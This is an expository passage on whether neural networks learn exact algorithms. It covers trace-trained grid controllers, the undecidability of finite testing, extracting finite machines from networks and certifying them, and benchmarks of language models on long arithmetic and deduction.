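Papazov and colleagues trained their networks on traces with hidden states. Each network used the unlimited grid from the definition of a trace as external memory and acted only as the controller, choosing what to write and where to move. It never had to hold a long number in its own memory, because the number stayed on the grid.

Their main controller is called a differentiable finite-state transducer. Its hidden state h is a list of d numbers, and for every symbol x it has three matrices of weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. On reading the symbol xₜ, it calculates

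hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁, ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ₋₁, m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ₋₁.

The list ŝₜ contains a score for each symbol the controller could write, and m̂ₜ contains a score for each move. It picks the symbol and move with the highest scores.

The parity machine shows how this works. Let the hidden state be (1, 0) when the number of 1s so far is even and (0, 1) when it is odd. The matrix A[1] swaps the two numbers, and A[0] leaves them unchanged. On the input 1011, a suitable controller then takes these steps:

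| Symbol read | Hidden state before | Scores for writing 0, 1 and blank | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | blank | right |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | blank | right |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | blank | right |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | blank | right |
| blank | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | stop |

In the same way, a controller with d numbers in its hidden state can imitate any grid machine with d states. A trained controller doesn't need such tidy numbers, since it only matters which score is highest.

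The hidden state after any number of steps is a product of matrices applied to the starting state. During training, a computer can therefore multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A trace of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds of multiplication instead of 1,024.

The traces come from an expert, which is a machine that Papazov and colleagues designed by hand for each task. During training, the controller receives the symbols that the expert read. For a trace of T steps, the loss, which gradient descent tries to reduce, is

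(1/2T) · Σₜ (‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖² + ‖m̂ₜ − mₜ‖²).

sₜ is a list with a 1 for the symbol the expert wrote and a 0 for every other symbol, and mₜ is the same kind of list for the move. Suppose the expert wrote 1 and the controller's scores for 0, 1 and blank are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so these scores add 0.14 to the sum, even though the controller would already write the right symbol.

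The loss contains no target for the hidden state. At the start of training, A leaves the hidden state unchanged and all scores are zero, so gradient descent has to find both a useful set of hidden states and the rules for moving between them.

### From three digits to 5,000

For binary addition, the controller trained on traces for 25 of the 196 pairs of binary strings with up to three digits each, or about an eighth. Decimal multiplication needed 10,000 traces, many more than the other tasks, but this is still less than a millionth of the 12 billion pairs of decimal strings with up to five digits each.

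Papazov and colleagues trained nine controllers for each task, with different training schedules. They limited the tests to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication.

| Task | Parameters | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in tests | Controllers that passed at the longest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
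| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

To pass, a controller had to match the expert's every symbol and move on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs in which each number repeats one digit, such as 777…7 and 444…4. Adding two numbers of five thousand 9s each takes 50,070,010 steps, and multiplying two numbers of a thousand 9s each takes 15,012,991.

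The tests on repeated digits were a response to the Neural GPU's failures. All nine controllers for binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits.

Neither kind of test includes a carry that passes through thousands of columns, as in 999…9 + 1. When each number repeats a single digit, either every column produces its own carry or there are no carries. In ten random pairs of 5,000-digit numbers, the longest stretch of columns that only pass on a carry is usually about five in decimal and 15 in binary. This gap is less serious than it would be for a Neural GPU, because the expert adds one column at a time and needs only two digits and the incoming carry for each. The proofs about controllers extracted from the trained networks also cover these sums.

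It isn't clear why training works so well with so few short examples. Papazov and colleagues constructed other controllers that match every possible trace of the training length and fail on longer numbers, but gradient descent often avoids such solutions.

A controller variant whose weights are probabilities reached the longest lengths in five of nine configurations for each binary task. In decimal arithmetic, it couldn't fit even small training sets.

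### Learning to run other machines

For the most ambitious task, the expert was a universal simulator, a 15-state grid machine that can run any Turing machine with the symbols 0, 1 and blank. The grid contains a table of the simulated machine's instructions, and the simulated machine's tape is below the table. Each row holds one instruction, such as "in state 0, on reading 1, write 0, move right and go to state 2".

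The simulator has three movable bookmarks. One marks the current position on the simulated tape, another marks the instructions for the current state, and the third marks the place in the instruction that the simulator is reading. The simulator can jump to any bookmark, which saves many steps of moving between the instruction table and the tape.

A controller with 4,335 parameters learned to act as this simulator from 75 traces of five programs running on inputs of at most five symbols. Papazov and colleagues then tested it on ten programs with inputs of up to 500 symbols. It matched the expert at every step, including in the longest run, which took more than 15 million steps. Five of the ten programs had not appeared in training, including one that reverses its input and one that copies it. Two of the ten grew with the input, one of them from 21 states in training to 2,001 in the tests.

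All three controllers trained for 500,000 updates (with 75, 150 or 225 traces) passed on all ten programs. The corresponding controllers trained for 250,000 updates passed on eight or nine.

Learning the simulator still means learning a single machine. That machine can compute a new function only if someone writes a program for the function on the grid. It doesn't learn the function from examples, so the result doesn't show how to identify every computable function from data.

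### What changed along with the traces

Training also worked without the controller's special form. Papazov and colleagues replaced the controller with an ordinary recurrent network and with a GRU, a recurrent network that learns how much of its hidden state to update at each step. Both learned binary addition from 25 traces and binary multiplication from 100, and both passed the tests at the longest lengths. The sizes and training settings differed, so these runs don't show which type of controller learns best.

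Performance sometimes fell with further training. After 200,000 updates, the main controller for binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits and the repeated-digit tests at 2,630. After 300,000 updates, these lengths had fallen to 1,258 and 1,062. After 400,000, it passed both kinds of test at 5,000 digits.

All of these controllers were trained with both traces and the grid, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The setup used by Papazov and colleagues differs from the Neural GPU's in training signal, memory and network. They also count examples differently, since a single trace provides a target for every step. Training the same controller on the same grid with answers alone would test the effect of the traces more directly, and training it on traces without the grid would test the effect of the memory.

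A 2016 experiment by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues came close to the first of these tests. They trained a recurrent controller that moved over an input grid and wrote its output on a tape. It learned either from an expert's actions or from rewards for correct output. According to Papazov and colleagues, this training needed a carefully chosen sequence of problems, and standard Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards, failed on most of the tasks. Learning from answers can therefore be difficult even with an external memory, although that system differed from the new one in other ways.

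Traces also require someone who already knows the algorithm. Papazov and colleagues designed each expert, chose its symbols and, for the simulator, added the bookmarks. The network had to work out the expert's hidden states. In most experiments they also gave the controller as many hidden numbers as the expert had states, though this choice mattered less than the others. For binary addition, where the expert has 11 states, controllers with 8, 14 and 17 numbers also reached 5,000 digits, and only the one with 5 did not.

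Neural Programmer-Interpreters, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, need still more detailed training traces. These also record which subprogram is running, such as one that adds a single column, and when it calls another subprogram or finishes. The network learns to use the current subprogram and the part of the workspace it can see to choose the next call.

In 2017, Cai, Shin and Song trained this system on recursive programs, in which a subprogram handles a small part of the problem and then calls itself on the rest. Each call starts with a fresh hidden state, so only finitely many situations can arise. This let them check every situation and prove that the trained network correctly adds decimal numbers of any length.

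Their system was trained on 200 traces with numbers of up to three digits and reached 5,000 digits in tests. Papazov and colleagues reached the same length in decimal addition with 250 traces and no subprogram labels. The labels therefore don't seem to have greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but they did divide the computation into parts small enough to check completely.

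## Checking that a trained network has learned the exact algorithm

Cai, Shin and Song could prove their network correct because every subprogram started with a fresh hidden state, which left only finitely many situations to check. A controller that carries its hidden state through a whole computation can have infinitely many histories. We can test it on longer and longer inputs, but we need another kind of argument to show that it is right on every input.

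### Why testing cannot settle the question

Papazov and colleagues prove (Lemma 4.1) that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of grid machines, when to stop testing whether they produce the same traces. Given the two machines' tables, the algorithm would have to return a length L such that if the machines produce the same traces on all inputs of up to L symbols, they do so on every input. If we could calculate L, testing would be enough.

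The proof uses a pair of machines like Y and N from the proof about characteristic sets. They always stop, and they behave differently on some input if and only if a given Turing machine T halts. If we could calculate L for them, we could find out whether T halts by running both on every input of up to L symbols, but no algorithm can determine whether T halts for every T.

For any two machines, testing all inputs up to some finite length is enough to tell whether they differ, but no algorithm can find that length for every pair. Finite automata are easier to check because they have no grid. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish automata with at most c states.

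Transformers have the same difficulty as grid machines, even with only two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove this using C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols. They show that C-RASP programs can express equations in whole numbers. For example, this string represents 2 · 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability:

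xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The string contains two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capitals are separate symbols. A program can check the length of every block by comparing running counts. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and at every Y there must have been equally many z's and Z's.

We can combine such checks to turn any equation into a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution. If the test length were computable, we could determine whether the equation has a solution by comparing this program with one that accepts nothing. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can determine this for all equations.

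The result applies to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, the part that combines information from different positions. If a transformer also rounds inside attention, a test length is computable, but that length can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. With 16 bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings with at least 65,536 a's. Tests on shorter strings would not distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

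### Wrong machines that match all the training data

Papazov and colleagues also construct wrong machines for the tasks their controllers learned. Their expert for binary addition has 11 states and starts by moving right across the first number until it reaches the plus sign. The wrong machine has 14 states because it also counts the digits it passes, and it stops if it reaches a fourth digit.

On 1111 + 1, both machines write the fourth 1 back unchanged, but then the expert moves right and the wrong machine stops. The expert ends with 10000 on the grid, while the wrong machine leaves 1111+1. Their traces are identical when the first number has at most three digits, so training on all 196 pairs of strings with up to three digits, instead of 25, would not have ruled out the wrong machine.

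The wrong machine for binary multiplication has 38 states, compared with the expert's 32. It matches the expert on all 3,844 pairs of strings of up to five digits each, but stops at the sixth digit of the first number.

The controllers were large enough to learn these wrong machines. The addition controllers with 14 and 17 numbers in their hidden state could have reproduced the 14-state machine, yet they passed the tests at 5,000 digits. Papazov and colleagues also trained larger controllers whose weights are probabilities, with hidden states of 22 or 33 numbers for addition and 64 or 96 for multiplication. In each task, five of six passed at the longest test length. The failures may have had causes other than these wrong machines.

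The data therefore did not determine the algorithm. Something about gradient descent, the form of the controller and its starting weights favoured rules that also worked on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues leave open where this bias comes from and how reliable it is. Identification by enumeration also favours some programs over others, but later examples correct its wrong guesses. Training here used only short examples, which could not have corrected a wrong choice between these machines.

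### A possible source of the bias

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied a similar bias in a recurrent network that learned parity. They trained it on all strings of up to ten bits and extracted an automaton from its hidden states after every pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree, with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and the network then generalized to much longer strings. They tested lengths of up to 10,000.

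The proposed explanation for why hidden states merge is that nearby states produce similar outputs. Suppose two strings lead to nearby hidden states and need the same outputs after every continuation in the data. If the network already gives the right output for one string, moving the other string's hidden state closer to that one's reduces the error. The theory predicts that only such pairs merge, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment were of this kind. Merging also requires enough data and small enough starting weights.

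Here too, a wrong automaton could have fit the training data. An automaton that counts 1s modulo 11 and outputs whether the remainder is odd is correct on all strings of up to ten bits but wrong on a string of eleven 1s. It has separate states for remainders 0 and 2, although no continuation in the data distinguishes them. Merging combines such states.

The wrong adder makes a similar distinction when it counts the digits it has passed, so merging might explain why the controllers did not learn it. But van Rossem and Saxe's theory models networks flexible enough to behave like any smooth function, whereas the controllers only multiply matrices, so their training may work differently.

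### Extracting a finite machine

To prove a controller correct on every input, we need a description of what it does. A controller with eleven 32-bit numbers in its hidden state is already a finite machine, but it has more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible hidden states. Papazov and colleagues use two methods to extract a much smaller machine.

One method builds a new machine by grouping the trained controller's similar hidden states. It runs the controller on sample inputs, records every hidden state, and links any two within a distance ε of each other. Each linked group becomes a state of the new machine. If the controller writes or moves differently within a group after reading the same symbol, the groups are too coarse, so the method halves ε and starts again. If the actions agree but the next hidden states fall into several groups, it merges those groups and repeats the check.

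The resulting machine reproduces all the sample runs but leaves undefined anything the controller never did in them. For binary addition, 100 runs gave 23 groups. Merging states with identical behaviour left 22, twice as many as the expert has.

The other method works for controllers whose weights are probabilities, with a list of probabilities for what comes next given each combination of a hidden coordinate and a symbol. Further training adds a penalty of 1 − Σp² for each list. The penalty is 0.5 for a list of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.02 for a list of 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty's coefficient rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ over 5,000 updates, until nearly all the probability in each list is on one option. The extracted machine always takes that option.

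### Proving that the machine matches the expert

Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's procedure into phases, such as "scan towards the plus sign" or "propagate a carry". For each phase, they list the corresponding states of the extracted machine. They then check that, for every symbol that can occur in that phase, both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and continue in the same next phase. When propagating a carry in binary addition, both machines do the following:

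| Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | propagate a carry |
| 0 or blank | 1 | down | return to the marker |

These two rows cover carries of every length, including the very long ones that the tests of the network left out.

The rest of the proof is a step-by-step induction, like the one for machines that fit every trace. Both machines start on the same grid in the same phase, and the checks ensure that they match after every step until they stop together.

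The proof also has to show that the phases cover everything that can happen. For addition, it uses the fact that after k digits of the second number have been processed, the running total equals the first number plus the value of those k digits. In 101 + 11, for example, the total goes from 101 to 110 and then to 1000.

There are eight such proofs, which Papazov and colleagues call certificates.

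| Task | States of the expert | Extraction method | States of the extracted machine | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | grouping | 22 | 50 |
| Binary addition | 11 | probabilities | 17 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | grouping | 61 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | probabilities | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | grouping | 52 | 266 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | grouping | 182 | 1,509 |
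| Universal simulator | 15 | grouping | 44 | 160 |
| Universal simulator | 15 | probabilities | 28 | 162 |

The arithmetic proofs cover all pairs of non-empty numbers, including numbers of different lengths and numbers with leading zeros. The simulator proofs cover every correctly encoded Turing machine with the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on every non-empty input. The simulator extracted by grouping fails on an empty input because it has no rule for reading a blank at the start.

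OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. A program checks the lists of transitions, while the arguments that the phases cover every case are ordinary written mathematics.

These proofs don't contradict Lemma 4.1, which only rules out a single method that works for all pairs of machines. Each proof uses facts about one particular algorithm, such as the running total in addition.

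### What remains unproved about the networks

The certificates apply to the extracted machines. To show that the original networks are also exact, Papazov and colleagues need assumptions about how the networks behave on all inputs, and they have tested these assumptions only on samples.

Machines extracted by grouping are assumed not to change with further runs of the network. In binary addition, the machine stopped changing after the first few of the 100 sample runs. In decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence for the assumption is weaker. No number of runs can prove the assumption, since a longer input might still produce a new kind of hidden state.

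For controllers whose weights are probabilities, they assume that the hidden state always stays close enough to the extracted machine's state that the right actions keep the highest scores. After the extra training, the largest probability in each list was within about 0.00000012 of 1 for the arithmetic controllers. Even so, if that much probability leaked away at every step and never returned, half of the total could be in the wrong place after about four million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million steps. Longer training made the leaks far smaller, but a proof would also have to bound the rounding errors.

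Someone who needs a guarantee can avoid these assumptions by using the extracted machine instead of the network. They can also turn the machine's table back into a controller whose weights are all 0 or 1, which reproduces the machine exactly despite rounding.

### Extraction from other networks

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, build the finite states into the network from the start, so they can prove that the learned algorithms are correct on any test data. However, their training data include the algorithm's state transitions, which are not shown in the traces that Papazov and colleagues use.

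Other methods extract a readable model without proving that it is correct on every input. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to build an automaton as a simplified model of a recurrent network whose inputs are lists of real numbers.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small transformers. They prove that a transformer can be translated exactly into a program if its normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, are linear. This program can be exponentially large, so they remove the parts that have little effect and replace others with simple operations.

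The method accepts the shorter program if it matches the transformer's predictions on at least 90% of test inputs. It often found short, readable programs in transformers that generalized to longer inputs, including programs for copying text and counting brackets. It did not succeed on transformers that failed to generalize.

A readable program is easier to reason about than a list of weights, but someone still has to prove it correct. Yang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can do this for every C-RASP program, and the language used by Huang and colleagues can express every C-RASP program if we round its intermediate values.

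### Is exactness too hard to verify to be a useful goal?

György and colleagues consider the objection that verifying exactness is too hard. Even for a network that compares two 32-bit numbers, we might have to test all 2⁶⁴ pairs (about 18 quintillion). They reply that researchers could develop formal proofs, search for inputs that make the network fail, and design networks that are easier to verify. They also argue that designing a method that learns exactly is a separate goal from checking whether it has succeeded, so exactness can guide research even where nobody can verify it yet.

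The work needed to verify a learner depends on its form. If a linear classifier compares two 32-bit numbers, we can group the pairs by the highest bit in which they differ and by which number has the 1 there. This gives 64 groups, and pairs of equal numbers form one more. For each group, we can calculate the lowest or highest possible total directly from the weights. These 65 calculations determine whether the classifier is exact, without testing any pairs.

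The controllers on the grid are also unusually easy to analyse, and Papazov and colleagues had the expert's complete table to compare them with. Reasoning in ordinary language has no such table, and the same statement can be worded in many ways. György and colleagues suggest asking models to answer in a fixed format, which makes the answers easier to check, but a proof of exactness would still have to cover every way of asking the question.

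## What deployed language models show

Developers train deployed language models in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Some of this text gives only questions and answers, but textbooks, forum posts and program documentation work through problems step by step. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which often contain written reasoning. After that, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that reinforcement learning allows training on tasks so long that human demonstrations would cost too much.

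### Does Gold's theorem limit these models?

Papazov and colleagues correctly conclude from Gold's theorem that neither input-output pairs nor rewards for correct output are enough to identify every computable function. This doesn't mean that training on answers must fail for a particular task such as arithmetic or logic, because answers alone are enough to identify functions computable within a time limit of a known form.

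A deployed model works within a fixed limit on computation. Suppose it accepts at most a million tokens and writes at most 64,000. Each token takes a bounded amount of computation, so the model produces every answer within a fixed number of steps. It can accept only finitely many inputs, so a learner could in principle store all the answers in a table. Gold's proof needs infinitely many inputs, so it does not apply to such a model. Even if the model's limits grew with the length of the input, the functions it could compute would still be identifiable if the limits grew by a known formula.

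Many models can also write a program and have a computer run it. The program can then be exact on inputs far longer than the model could handle itself. Gold's theorem still applies to finding an arbitrary program from examples alone, but users rarely ask for that. They write requests such as "add these numbers", which name the function they want, while Gold's learner receives no description of its target.

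The training data also include worked solutions. The length of a solution gives a rough idea of how long the computation takes, and even a rough upper bound on running time is enough to remove Gold's barrier. However, the theorems about time bounds and traces assume data without errors, and ordinary text contains errors. Rewards for final answers add no information beyond the answers themselves, but by that stage the model can already write out steps. How well such rewards work then depends on the amount of data and computation, which Gold's theorem doesn't address.

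### Long sums and products

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave several models 220 random arithmetic problems on 31 October 2026. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including reasoning, and the listed settings include no tools. The table shows how many problems the three strongest general-purpose models got right.

| Problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
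|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sums of 10 to 100 digits | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 sums of 300 digits | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| 20 sums of 1,000 digits | 19 | 17 | 9 |
| 120 products of 2 to 20 digits | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Most of Gemini's failures on the longest sums came from running out of tokens. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers in the same form as the correct ones, with 1 to 637 wrong digits. The perfect scores on products don't rule out errors, since a model that gets 2.4% of such products wrong has about a 5% chance of getting all 120 right.

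This is a large improvement within a year. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reported that frontier models got more than half of 8-digit multiplications right, but all the models it tested failed at 15 digits. The tests used different problems and settings, so they don't give an exact rate of progress.

What a language model can compute depends heavily on whether it may write out its work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that frontier models still could not do 5-digit multiplication when they had to answer without written reasoning. This result is about the steps a model writes when it answers, and doesn't show whether the model needed to see such steps in training.

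The mistakes of earlier models give some idea of how they add. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifted one number out of line with the other before adding. In the other, it carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9, or failed to carry from a column that added up to 10.

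The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each column that involves a carry, it gets a sum with 50 such columns right about 61% of the time. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. An exact rule for adding one column at a time would produce neither pattern.

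### Following a procedure for many steps

To add long numbers, a model must have the right method and execute it without errors. Sinha and colleagues tested only the execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add. They measured the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

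GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without written reasoning reached at most six. If the errors at each word were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 9,750 words, because 80% accuracy over t words requires an accuracy of 0.8^(1/t) on each word.

However, errors sometimes depended on earlier errors. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the words one at a time and replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Models that answered directly, including very large ones, then made more new mistakes, but the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

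*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used real programs, with tools and code execution turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer runs of the same programs. Length alone may not explain the decline, because the longer runs often also involved different branches and larger values. The model predicted the values of selected variables correctly 65.5% of the time when the program stopped inside a loop and 63.5% of the time when it stopped just after the loop.

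A Turing machine's table specifies its procedure completely. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, gave four models the tables of 116 random machines and asked for one step at a time. Accuracy fell sharply after 20 steps. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps, and only when they could see all their earlier replies. Those replies may have served as examples, since every run stopped at the first mistake and they therefore contained only correct steps. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that a model's earlier answers can mislead it. The experiment used default settings and models that are now old, so its results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

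### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues made a small model far more reliable by changing the system around it (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

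Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini choose one move at a time. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used the new positions in the calls for the next move. The whole run contained no errors.

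Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. A lead of k votes then selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of a million correct moves is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues, rather than the model, worked out the strategy and divided the task into steps.

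Other long tasks also depend heavily on passing information from one step to the next. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into 128 bits, through 196 dependent calls to exact tools. The model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from call to call. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a result were correct, but another 71 runs, including aborted development runs, never produced one. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round.

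### Do models still fail at easy deductions?

In 2025, György and colleagues claimed that even the most advanced AI systems regularly failed at easy deductive problems. They cited mistakes in counting, simple ciphers and word problems about families, as well as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate at planning trips. They acknowledged that newer models often fixed reported failures, but expected people to keep finding new failures of the same kind.

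Their claim describes the models of that time. In October 2026, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested eight newer models on if-then rules in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Only one rule could establish each conclusion, so the models never had to choose between rules. All eight were almost perfect on short chains of rules, but most were close to the 50% expected from guessing on chains of more than ten. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on chains of up to 16 rules but fell to 67% at 20.

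Only the individual steps of these deductions are easy. The largest problems had about 62,000 tokens of rules and facts, although an ordinary logic program solved them in half a second. Most of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues note that a higher limit might have improved the results. They didn't test the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

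Some correct answers also had faulty reasons. At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 correctly answered that 84 statements were unprovable, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries for those answers named the fact that was actually missing. The problems on which models fail have become much longer since 2025, but the models still don't meet György and colleagues' standard of being right on every well-formed input.

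### Why these results cannot be traced to the training data

A model that multiplies 20-digit numbers correctly may have learned the method from worked examples in textbooks, from rewards for correct products, or from both. It is hard to tell which, because developers don't publish the full training data and each stage of training builds on the previous one. The model's success therefore doesn't show that answers alone were enough. If a model fails, the cause could be too few traces, but it could equally be how the digits are grouped or a limit on the length of the reply.

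To isolate the effect of the examples, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data. Meta did something close to this with its Code World Model. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that adding step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter version raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, which still left about a quarter of its predictions wrong. After further fine-tuning, the model's success rate at repairing real software was almost the same with the records (18.4%) as without them (18.6%).

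### Exactness from outside the model

An inexact model can be part of an exact system, and the simplest way to build one is to let the model run code. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers much more reliably when it could run code, usually a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

In Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, a small language model does arithmetic on a sheet of cells, seeing only the current operation and three cells at each step. An ordinary program moves this view and writes down the model's output. The model handled all 2,446 possible views correctly. Like Cai, Shin and Song's check of every situation, this check covers calculations of any length, provided that the surrounding program is correct and the hardware behaves as it did during the check.

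Mohsenvand also proves that no such finite test exists if each step can read all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, we can construct a model whose slight bias towards a wrong answer grows as the text gets longer. The bias is too weak to change any answer in the tests, but it makes the model answer wrongly once the text is long enough. Even a perfect score on all 220 arithmetic problems would therefore not have proved that GPT-6.1 Sol adds exactly.

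Proof checkers such as Isabelle are another way to get exact results. A language model can propose many invalid proofs without compromising the result, because the checker rejects them and one valid proof is enough. The proofs that GPT-6 Astra generated for the machines extracted by Papazov and colleagues rely partly on a check by a separate program.

A checker needs a precise statement to prove. A finite set of input-output examples doesn't provide one, because many functions fit the same examples. But given a definition of addition, a proof can establish that a program follows it for every pair of numbers, however the model found the program.
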